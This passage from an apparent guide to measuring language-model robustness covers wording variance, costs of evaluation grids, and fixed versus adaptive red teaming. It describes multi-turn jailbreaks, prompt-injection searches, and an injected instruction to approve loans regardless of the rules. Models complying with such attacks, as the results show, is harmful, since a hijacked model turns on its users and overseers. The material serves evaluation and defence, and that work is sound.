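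The same calculation applies to a robustness figure. A developer who chooses the variants after seeing the results can report a much smaller spread than the model would show on a new set of variants. Publishing the variants before the run prevents this.

### How wording can matter so little and so much

Shares of a few per cent or less seem inconsistent with the brittleness scores in Brittlebench, where roughly half the variance was within items for most open-weight models, and with the 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found on one task. The figures differ partly because they measure different things.

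In the worked example, the variant part is 0.002 of the total variance of 0.172, or about 1%. The variant, interaction and chance parts together come to 0.072, or 42%, and a brittleness score based on one answer per cell includes all three. Two testers could therefore measure the same model and report different figures, one that wording explains 1% of the variance and the other that 42% of it is within items. Much of the difference comes from the interaction part, which mostly cancels out in the mean but not in a worst-case score.

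Templates can also account for a small share of the variance and still produce a wide spread in scores. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the spread was fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first whatever the template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. The expected range of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about five standard deviations, so a 10-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points and a variance of 0.0004. For a model with 70% accuracy, that is only 0.2% of the total variance.

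A tester can't always safely ignore wording just because its share is small. With 1,200 items in one variant, the variant term makes up 93% of the variance of the mean, because the extra items reduced every term except that one.

The rest of the explanation is that testers use different variants. Brittlebench used very heavy typos, and Sclar and colleagues searched for damaging formats. Messing's MMLU wordings were much milder. He also wrote a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers hit the length limit before reaching a choice. He excluded it because it no longer asked for the same kind of answer. Keeping it and marking the unfinished answers as wrong would have raised the share of the mean's variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion seems right, but with so few variants, a single faulty one can dominate the result.

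### Estimating the grid from part of its cells

A tester with many variants can run some of the cells and use a statistical model to predict the rest. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. The model gives each template a quality θ and each question a difficulty β:

Probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

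If a template has a quality of 1.5 and a question has a difficulty of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance of a right answer is 73%. With a template of quality 0.5, it is 50%.

To choose cells evenly, the harness takes a template with the fewest answers so far at each step and pairs it with a question that also has the fewest. PromptEval then fits the qualities and difficulties to the observed answers, predicts the missing cells, and averages the observed and predicted results for each template to estimate its score. The tester can read off the median or the worst 5% from these scores.

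The basic version has one unknown for every template and every question, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred answers. The better versions describe each template by its features, such as the presence of colons or dashes, or by 25 numbers derived from its text. Answers to similar templates can then improve the estimate for a template with few answers.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with 200 to 1,600 answers for each model and task. Even the basic version estimated the distribution of scores much better than averaging each template's few answers. The better versions could accurately estimate the median with 200 answers, around 1% of the full grid, but usually needed more to estimate the scores of the best and worst templates. On MMLU, the team could estimate the distribution over 100 templates with as many calls as it takes to run two templates in full.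 The advantage shrank when they cut the number of templates to a fifth, so a grid with 12 variants would probably gain less.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, asked how many variants a tester needs in the first place. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error and a risk of exceeding it. They suggest 1 point and 10%.
2. Define the set of permitted changes, such as new instructions or answer formats.
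3. Run a cheap reference model on 100 random variants. Draw many smaller samples from these and find the smallest size at which the sample's mean and variance are nearly always close enough to those of all 100.
4. Run every model on that number of variants, and report the distribution of scores.

This method makes no assumption about how wordings and items combine, and it works with any kind of score. But the average over 100 variants is only an estimate of the true average, and a sample of 80 contains most of those same variants. The method will therefore underestimate the number of variants required when that number is close to 100.

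Lior and colleagues also found that the number of variants needed differs between models. On MMLU, the variance across rewordings was 0.0002 for Llama-3.3-70B, the reference model in their main experiment, and 0.0031 for DeepSeek-V3. It rounded to zero for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the planning formula, keeping the mean within 1 point with 90% confidence would take about five variants for Llama but 84 for DeepSeek-V3. A small pilot on each target model is safer than relying on a single reference model.

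### Deciding where to send the next call

Adaptive methods use the answers so far to choose the next cell. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, developed one for repeated scores from a judge model. It scores every answer a few times, then gives each new call to the answer with the highest ratio of estimated variance to number of existing scores, with an allowance for uncertainty in the variance estimate. Answers with erratic scores therefore get many more calls than those the judge always scores the same. In their experiments, the method needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to reach the same accuracy.

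A tester who wants to minimise the largest error for any single answer should make the number of calls for each answer proportional to its variance. Making it proportional to the standard deviation instead gives the most precise overall mean and spreads the calls more evenly.

A small test can mislead developers who want the best template, because the top scorer is often just lucky. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between evaluation conditions, especially with small budgets. Its remedy is to choose the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a margin for uncertainty. Suppose one template scores 90% on 20 answers and another scores 86% on 200. With a margin of two standard errors, their lower bounds are 77% and 81%, so the developer should choose the second.

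### Rare failures

None of these shortcuts reliably estimates a worst-case score. PromptEval's model has no interaction term between template and question, so it treats a template that is bad for one question as somewhat bad for all of them. In the invented three-question grid, the polite request and the typo each scored 2 of 3 but failed on different items. The basic Rasch model would give both wordings the same quality and predict the same results for them, so it could estimate their average scores correctly and still miss which items each one fails on. PromptEval does estimate the score of the worst 5% of templates, but that isn't a worst-case score either, because it is still an average over all the questions.

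Adaptive repeats have a similar weakness. If a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time, all five answers in a sample of five will be refusals in about 90% of cases. The cell looks stable, so the method tends to send its remaining calls elsewhere.

The problem is worst when failures are rare across the whole grid. Suppose a model complies in three of 1,200 cells, each on a different item, so that its worst-case score is 97%. A tester who runs a random 100 of those cells has a 77% chance of seeing no failures. A Rasch model fitted to those 100 refusals would predict a refusal in all the remaining cells, although the data are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, or about 35 cells. Even a tester who runs 600 cells will miss all three failures about one time in eight.

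## What a grid costs on paid APIs and on local models

To be sure of finding three failures in 1,200 cells, a tester has to run every cell. Generating the standing grid's 6,000 short text answers with one of the leading commercial models costs only about $82.

### The API bill

Providers charge one price for the tokens they receive (input) and a higher one for the tokens the model writes (output). The bill for a grid is:

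Cost = answers × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + cost of the judge

Suppose each prompt has 400 tokens and each answer 600. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

Input: 6,000 × 400 = 2.4 million tokens, which cost $9.60

Output: 6,000 × 600 = 3.6 million tokens, which cost $72.00

The total is $81.60. Providers generally bill a model's internal reasoning as output, so 2,400 tokens of reasoning before each 600-token answer would raise the total to $369.60. The table gives the same calculation for four Claude models.

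| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Grid with 600 output tokens per answer | Grid with 3,000 output tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $163 | $739 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $82 | $370 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $41 | $185 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2 | $9 |

OpenAI's prices vary even more. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists output prices as of 24 September ranging from $1.20 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna to $180 for GPT-5.5 Pro. At $180, the grid's 3.6 million output tokens would cost $648. Older models can cost more than newer ones. The same grid costs $306 on Claude Opus 4.1, an older model that Anthropic still lists at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens.

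These estimates depend on accurate token counts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) allows for an error of 10% either way, because different companies' models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Answer length is harder to predict, especially if one variant asks for an explanation and another for a single letter. Running a few items in every variant first gives a much better estimate.

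Suppose a judge model reads 1,200 tokens per answer (the scoring criteria, the original request and the answer) and writes a 100-token verdict. Judging all 6,000 answers with Claude Sonnet 5.5 then costs $20.40. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects test results in a common format, assumes that a judge adds 60% to the number of tokens. If the judge reads only the final answer, longer reasoning by the target model doesn't raise the cost of judging.

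The cost of judging grows when testers score the same answers repeatedly. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports about $200,000 of API spending, with judging costs of the same order as the cost of generating the transcripts. The team judged existing transcripts many times to check its results.

**Batches.** Anthropic's Batch API halves both prices for requests that can wait. The target and judge then cost $51 instead of $102. A safety grid with 100 harmful items, 100 harmless ones and a second copy of the original wording has 13,000 answers, and would cost about $221 at full price or $111 in batches. The tester still has to shuffle the variants so that each batch contains a mixture.

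With **prompt caching**, a provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts with exactly the same text. The model still writes a new answer each time, so prompt caching is safe to use with repeated runs, unlike answer caches, which a tester has to switch off.

The saving applies only to a shared opening because the model's internal results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. The provider can reuse the results up to the first word that changes, but it has to process the prompt again from that word onward.

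For Opus 5.5, storing the opening of a prompt for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs 0.05 times that price. If the target product puts a 5,000-token system prompt before every question, the grid grows by 30 million input tokens, which would cost $120 without caching. With caching, the reuses cost about $6, plus 2.5 cents each time the provider stores the system prompt.

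The prompts in the standing grid share no long opening, and their input costs only $9.60 in total. The five repeats of each prompt are identical, but shuffling may put them more than five minutes apart. If no prompt repeated within five minutes, caching would make the input 25% more expensive.

EvalDetectBench is much better suited to caching. Each prompt contains a long transcript followed by a question about whether it comes from a test or from real use. The question is worded in several ways, so prompts about the same transcript differ only at the end. Li and colleagues estimate that caching cuts the input to Anthropic's models by 30% to 40% in runs with several questions. A tester can copy this layout to save money, but has to use it for every variant, because the position of the question can affect the answer.

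For short answers, people may cost more than the models. Two readers checking 600 paraphrases and one reader labelling 600 answers need about 15 hours in total. At $30 an hour, that is $450, more than five times the Opus bill.

### Running the model on one's own machines

Anyone who runs an open-weight model pays for time on graphics processors (GPUs) instead of tokens:

Cost = (output tokens ÷ tokens per second ÷ 3,600) × hourly price ÷ share of paid time in use + set-up labour

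Throughput is the number of tokens per second that the machine generates across all the requests it is handling at once. It depends on the model, GPU, numerical precision, prompt length and serving software. Testers should measure it on a few hundred of their own prompts, so that it reflects the time the machine spends processing them.

Hourly GPU prices vary widely too. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) puts a GPU-hour at $0.90 on its authors' own cluster and about $3.48 at the market rate in May 2026. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) assumes $2.50 an hour for NVIDIA's H100. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates over $16 million for 1,152,000 GPU-hours on the newer, faster B200, or about $14 an hour.

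The next table shows the cost of running the standing grid on one GPU at $3.48 an hour. The calculation is based on a GPU that generates answers for half the paid time and spends the rest loading the model, waiting or sitting idle during debugging. The three speeds are illustrative.

| Throughput | Grid with 600 output tokens per answer | Grid with 3,000 output tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second | $70 | $348 |
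| 1,000 tokens per second | $7 | $35 |
| 3,000 tokens per second | $2 | $12 |

A slow local set-up can therefore cost nearly as much as Claude Opus 5.5, before counting labour. If a model is too large for one GPU, the tester pays for several. Brittlebench, a bigger project, used about 300 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,040 at the $3.48 rate.

Labour is often the largest cost. Someone has to install the serving software, check the chat template and debug failed runs. If this takes eight hours at $50 an hour, it costs $400, far more than the GPU time in most of these examples.

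### Hosted open-weight models and the break-even point

Many companies will run an open-weight model for a tester and charge by the token. This third option needs almost no set-up and can be very cheap. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* gives May 2026 prices of $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. At those prices, the standing grid costs $2.52.

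*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a bill of $30.66 for running 472 million tokens through Gemma 3 12B, Google's small open-weight model. That is about 79 times as many tokens as the standing grid uses, and the intermediary offered no batch discount. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports costs for a much longer kind of task, in which two models turned part of a mathematics textbook into proofs that a computer can check. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $4.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol an estimated $26.68, but the workflows and the amount of material covered differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

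A local set-up pays for itself after this many grids:

Grids to break even = set-up labour ÷ (API cost per grid − local cost per grid)

On a local machine that writes 1,000 tokens per second, each grid costs $6.96. Compared with paying full price for Opus 5.5, the tester recovers the $400 of labour after 5.4 grids, or about 32,000 answers. Compared with the batch-discounted price, it takes 11.8 grids, or about 71,000 answers.

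This machine never breaks even against hosted gpt-oss, which costs $2.52 per grid. At 3,000 tokens per second, the local cost falls to $2.32 per grid, and the tester breaks even after 2,000 grids, or 12 million answers.

The comparison with the host matters more because both routes can run the same model. Running gpt-oss locally doesn't measure Opus, so it doesn't save the cost of testing Opus. For a given open-weight model, paying a host usually costs less than running it locally, unless the tester already has a GPU or can keep a fast one busy. The better reasons to run a model locally are what the tester can control and observe.

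### What published tests have cost

Most of the bills reported below are for tests that differ from a prompt grid, but they show what answers of different lengths cost. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether emotional stories sway models' decisions about loans, medical triage and grade appeals. *LatentMD* (2026) tests how well models handle Markdown formatting, and *FindStatBench* (2026) tests how well they write code for combinatorics. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* discusses the bill for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on many-step tasks.

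| Test | What the team ran | Bill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chun and Elkins, main experiment | 16,564 answers from eight models | $5.35 | 0.03 cents per answer |
| *LatentMD* | 4,179 prompts on each of three closed models | about $122 | 1 cent per answer |
| *FindStatBench* | 11 main runs | about $50.79 | $4.62 per run |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 agent runs | about $40,000 | $1.84 per agent run |

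Chun and Elkins kept their bill low by using short answers and small or inexpensive models. Calls averaged 568 tokens, of which about 160 were output. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 13% of the answers but accounted for half the cost, while 2,150 answers from a hosted Llama-3-8B cost 4 cents. The $5.35 covers only the main experiment, which they ran in February 2026. They estimate that repeating all ten experiments would cost about $65. The 14-model alignment project cost about $80 for roughly 12,000 answers.

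EvalDetectBench cost far more because each prompt contains a whole transcript. The paper's estimate for repeating the work is $4,369 at January 2026 list prices, or $2,184 with every call batched. With only the calls to Anthropic's models batched, as in the original work, the estimate is $2,627. These figures exclude the experiment that compared ways of choosing question wordings for each model, which would cost another $4,642 at list prices, more than the rest of the work combined.

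Reported costs often leave out early runs too. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* is unusual in disclosing that, for one of its methods, the published results cost $160,000 and pilots and abandoned versions cost another $32,000.

Agent runs cost much more. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, a grid of 6,000 runs would cost about $11,000 for one model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost $320,000. The software around the model can matter as much as the model's price. On one web-browsing test, an agent cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded on 42%.

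Price can also limit what a study can find out. PaperBench, a test in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Many groups can't afford that, so OpenAI built a version that costs about $4,200 but doesn't run the agents' code, which means it can't test whether the code reproduces the papers' results.

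### What each route can measure

To find out whether the public can get a harmful answer from a closed model, a tester has to use the provider's service. An API test includes whatever filters the provider applies to API customers, which a test of downloaded weights cannot reproduce.

Anthropic sets rate limits by customer tier, and a tester limited to 50 requests a minute would need two hours to run the standing grid. Thousands of harmful requests from one account can look like an attack, and a provider's terms may forbid them even for research. A red team should read the terms and get written permission before it starts, because the provider may otherwise suspend the account halfway through the run.

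The provider can also change or withdraw the model. Chun and Elkins had to replace some models and hosts in a follow-up experiment because the earlier services had changed. Testers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of the model, if there is one, and finishing the grid within a few days.

They should also keep every raw answer, because they can't collect new ones once a model is retired. Anyone with the saved answers can score them again, which costs about $20 for the standing grid with the judge described above. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that the field wastes money by publishing only a single score, which leaves other teams to pay for the same run again.

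A tester who runs a model locally has a weights file that doesn't change. They can also fix the software, hardware and numerical precision, so another team can repeat the test years later. Local weights also let the tester read the probability the model gives each possible next token. If a question needs only a one-letter answer, the tester can read the probability of the right letter directly instead of estimating it from five repeats.

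Probabilities are even more useful for rare failures. Suppose a new wording lowers the chance of a refusal from 99.9% to 95%. All five of five repeats would still be refusals 77% of the time, so the tester would probably miss the change. On a local model, the tester can check whether the probability of starting with "I can't" has fallen. A fall is only a warning sign, since a model can begin with a refusal and then comply, or comply after a different opening.

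Hosted open-weight models share some weaknesses of both paid APIs and local models. The host chooses the precision and the chat template, and it may withdraw the model. Chun and Elkins could not test versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B without instruction training, as they had planned, because providers had dropped them. A team with its own GPU and a copy of the weights could still run that test.

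Cheap hosted models can also fail to return usable answers. In Chun and Elkins's main experiment, 18.5% of the answers from Llama-3.3-70B failed because of API errors or malformed output, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini had no failures.

For Mistral-7B, 134 of 1,080 answers were missing for prompts with a neutral story, but only 71 of 1,080 for prompts with an emotional one. The emotional stories appeared to lower its approval rate by 2.6 percentage points, the only effect among the eight models whose confidence interval excluded zero. But the missing answers could have shifted the result by as much as 5.8 points, so Chun and Elkins don't treat it as a firm finding.

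### Whether local results predict closed models

The evidence is mixed on whether closed models react to wordings in much the same way as small local models. Testers often assume they do and try their wordings on a small local model first.

Chun and Elkins found one result that held across model types. In their cases, explicit rules, such as a minimum credit score for a loan, determined the right decision. Replacing a neutral story with an emotional one of similar length raised the approval rate by an average of 0.3 points in the models they call frontier and lowered it by an average of 0.7 points in the open-source ones. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero. A tester who had tested only Llama would have correctly predicted that such stories hardly affect GPT-5 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

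A second experiment came out very differently. They inserted an instruction to approve the application whatever the rules said, which raised the average approval rate from 33.8% to 84.8%. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3 then approved every case. The approval rate rose by 69.6 points for Mistral-7B and 65.8 for GPT-5 Mini, but by only 0.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A local test on Mistral would have been a good guide to GPT-5 Mini and a useless one to Claude. (An order to ignore the rules is an attack, not a rewording, so it belongs in a separate part of a grid.)

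Small models may be more sensitive in general. *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 maths problems in each of 22 languages. Smaller models' scores were often unstable across groups of languages, while those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much steadier. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) paraphrased questions about how much a model would pay for features such as a harbour view, and Llama was generally the least robust of the models compared.

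This doesn't always hold, so a tester can't treat the local result as an upper limit. In the Brittlebench results, Qwen 3 8B lost 16.5 points of accuracy when the prompt was put in quotation marks, but only 0.6 when it was paraphrased with a new sentence structure. A tester who relied on Qwen would have concluded that quotation marks were the main danger and paraphrases were harmless. Claude Opus 4.5 did lose hardly anything to paraphrases, but it lost more to typos than to quotation marks. Both conclusions are wrong for GPT-5, which lost 0.8 points to quotation marks and 5.7 to paraphrases. None of the six open-weight models lost more than 1.2 points to these paraphrases, so testing more of them wouldn't have revealed GPT-5's weakness.

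Wordings don't always transfer between closed models either. In EvalDetectBench, one wording of the question of whether a transcript came from a test was among those selected for five of six closed models, but it did no better than chance on GPT-5.4. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised the score by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three of the six models gained nothing, and Li and colleagues point out that a tester can't know beforehand which models will gain.

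The models in all these comparisons differ in size, maker and training, so we can't tell which of these causes the differences in results. A direct test would run the same grid on a local and a closed model and check whether the wordings that hurt one model's results also hurt the other's. With one answer per cell, the closed model would need to give 1,200 answers, which cost about $16 on Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, using a local model as a substitute for the real target makes little sense for short text answers.

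Screening wordings on a local model first may still be worthwhile for agents, since 1,200 runs at the leaderboard's average price would cost about $2,200. The tester can run every wording locally, then run the most harmful ones on the closed model. The tester should also run a random selection of the wordings that did no harm locally, to be able to find any that affect only the closed model, as paraphrases did with GPT-5.

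## Fixed variants compared with attackers who adapt

Even when testers screen wordings on a local model, the test covers only wordings that somebody wrote in advance. A real attacker can read each refusal and try something new. Testers imitate this with an adaptive red team, in which the attacker is a person, a language model or some other program.

In a fixed test such as a prompt grid, the tester writes all the prompts, freezes them, sends every one and counts the failures. The target's answers have no effect on which prompts it gets next. An adaptive test works as a loop:

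1. The attacker starts with a goal, such as getting an answer to one harmful request, and writes a prompt.
2. The target answers.
3. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded and, if not, how close it came.
4. The attacker uses the answer and the score to write the next prompt, often by reworking the best attempt so far.
5. The loop stops when an attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker adapts within one conversation, so the target's input also includes its own earlier replies. Other attacks start a new conversation for each attempt.

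Fixed tests are better for comparing models because every model faces the same prompts, so a more skilful attacker can't explain a difference in results. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe a set of 1,849 prompts that their company, Scale AI, sent to six models in September 2026. The worst model, an open-weight release, gave a harmful answer to 44% of the prompts, and the two best did so for under 1%. These figures are Scale AI's own, and the company sells red teaming.

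Fixed tests also suit regression testing, where a developer reruns old tests after an update to check that nothing has got worse. An adaptive attacker would send different prompts to the old and new versions, so a change in the success rate could come from the model or from the attacker's luck.

Adaptive tests are better for finding failures. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets a harmful answer to a particular request. A grid with 12 random wordings has a 1.2% chance of including one that works, and a grid with 250 has a 22% chance. An attacker who learns from each answer can try wordings similar to those that came closest to working, and may succeed much sooner.

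### Why a low failure rate is not a ceiling

The confidence interval around a grid's failure rate doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to wordings like the ones in the grid, and an attacker looks for wordings that the tester didn't think of.

In a US government test of older models, repeating the same attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Adapting the attacks can raise it much more. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

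Comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks often change the test cases as well. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rate of the most successful attack on each of several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Averaged across the defences, the rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had chosen because those cases were vulnerable. That choice may explain part of the increase.

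*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it puts two defences through both kinds of test. It used prompt injections against Qwen3.6-27B, run as an agent that reads outside material such as emails. Five fixed attacks succeeded an average of 0.52% of the time against SecOPD, an existing defence, and 0.48% against the team's own, so the two looked equally safe. But an adaptive search with up to 248 attempts per task broke SecOPD on 12 of 40 tasks and the team's defence on 2.

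Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than fixed ones, though. One fixed attack hijacked an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B on 30% of 420 tasks. The better of two adaptive searches succeeded on only 7 of 40 tasks (17.5%), even though the team had picked those 40 because fixed attacks had succeeded on them against another model. The searches used a small, 4-billion-parameter attacker model. A low success rate from an adaptive test therefore applies only to the attacker and budget tested, and a better attacker may succeed more often.

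### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models. In the single-turn test, each model answered each of 2,006 prompts once, for a total of 30,090 answers. Many of these prompts were already disguised, for example by paraphrase or impersonation. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks in 97 conversations per model.

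The table shows the attack success rates of nine models. In the multi-turn test, six of them (four Claude models and two small versions of GPT-5.4) had rates between 12% and 16%.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
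| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The ranking changed too. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest success rate for attackers in the single-turn test and the lowest of all 15 models in the multi-turn test. GPT-5.4 looked far safer than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but far less safe in conversations, so a buyer's choice between them would depend on which test they read.

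The attacks within a conversation are probably not independent, so the multi-turn rates are less precise than they would be with 466 independent attacks. If each conversation counted as a single observation, a rate of 25% would have a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points. The reversal between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would still hold, but the order of the seven models between 11% and 16% would mean very little.

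It is also unclear how much of each rise comes from adaptation. Conley and Chang don't match the two tests request by request, so one may contain harder requests. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method can also score higher because it writes better prompts, better judges when to change direction, or has a larger search budget. As with the attacks on Llama 2 described earlier, a fair comparison would use the same goals and state the number of attempts.

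Against all three Nova models, however, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts, and Conley and Chang don't explain why. Cisco's team deliberately included single prompts with high success rates, so the multi-turn attackers may not have tried the techniques that work best on Nova. A multi-turn attacker can open the conversation with one of those single prompts, which succeeded against Nova Lite 64% of the time, so the model's multi-turn rate of 29% is unlikely to be the most that a persistent attacker could achieve.

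A tester needs both single-turn and multi-turn scores. Chang says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that single-turn scores cover "scenarios that attackers don't use", but the Nova results suggest otherwise, since an attacker would have good reason to use a single prompt that works most of the time.

The choice of model and settings affected success rates more than the attackers' strategy did. Averaged across all the models, each of the five strategy families, such as role-play and gradual escalation, succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time. Within each family, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, so a result for that model means little unless it states whether reasoning was on. Cisco, which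 sells AI security products, tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, and those could change the rates.

### More attacks, weaker defence

Developers often retrain a model to resist the attacks that an adaptive search finds. He and colleagues tested whether a search that finds more attacks leads to a better defence.

They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks. Each program trains a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it whenever one succeeds. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. On Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith collected 1,783 and RL-Hammer 1,671.

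The team retrained both models on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learned to repeat what it had done on the clean task, despite the injection. In reward training, it practised under attack and earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. The team then tried three new attacks, one fixed and two adaptive, on 40 tasks from another benchmark. The table shows how many of these tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for a third attack program, which the team built.

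| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | Attacks from the team's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but only the gap between 11 and 19 is large. Those two results differ by 20 percentage points. The standard error is about 11 if they are treated as separate samples, so the difference is just short of the usual threshold for significance. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and on Llama PISmith's collection was only 7% larger. If the choice of collection made no difference, PISmith's would still do worse in at least three of four comparisons about 31% of the time. This is weak evidence that a larger collection weakens the defence, but it does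 not support the assumption that more attacks make a better defence.

The 40 tasks were also hard cases, since fixed attacks had already succeeded on all of them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. And a low count can mean that the agent has stopped doing its job. After imitation training on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks, Llama completed about 16% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 40% before training.

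He and colleagues suspect that PISmith got many of its extra successes by using a few techniques on more tasks. Both programs are supposed to produce varied attacks, but they measure variety by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, says the likely result is more copies of the same attacks without more coverage.

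To check this, the team had a language model explain how each successful attack worked, leaving out the details of the task. A program then reduced the explanations to 32 recurring techniques, and a judge model rated from 0 to 1 how well these accounted for a family of attacks that was not used in the search. If a search keeps finding new techniques, the score should rise as its collection grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the early rounds.

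The team's own program earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that its existing list doesn't cover. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and its attacks gave the best defence in all four set-ups. It also collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama), so a large collection can work well if it is varied. The programs differed in other ways too, and nobody has checked the judge's ratings against human ones. He and colleagues therefore don't claim that lack of variety fully explains the weaker defences.

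### Counting techniques instead of prompts

A fixed test set made up of attacks found by a search has the same problem. Suppose a red team finds 400 successful prompts, of which 380 use one technique and the other 20 are spread over nine more. If the developer blocks only the common technique, the success rate on the 400 prompts falls from 100% to 5%. That drop overstates the repair, because an attacker needs only one working technique and nine of the ten still work.

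Removing near-duplicates, as one would with paraphrases, doesn't fix this. Two attacks can work the same way with few words in common, and a program can flag two different techniques as near-duplicates because both prompts mention the same email address.

The tester therefore has to group attacks by how they work. For each technique in an attack, He and colleagues record a short name, the passage that uses it and an explanation that would apply to any task. In a small collection, two people can label the attacks independently, as with paraphrases. They should agree on the categories before comparing models, because splitting one technique into five makes a search look more varied than it was.

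The report should then give the number of techniques, the success rate of each, and an average that weights every technique equally. In the example, that average is still 90% after the repair.

### Searching first and measuring afterwards

A tester can use an adaptive search to find techniques and a fixed test to measure them. For example, the tester could use 40 of the standing grid's 100 harmful requests for the search and the other 60 for the measurement.

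In the search, the attacker gets up to 250 attempts at each of the 40 requests, or at most 10,000 answers per target. Every target should face the same attacker with the same budget. If the tester searches only against model A and then compares A with B, A will look worse than it should, because the attacks were chosen because they work on A. The tester can also search on models that aren't part of the comparison. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) uses a small group of such development models to turn attacks into a reusable benchmark.

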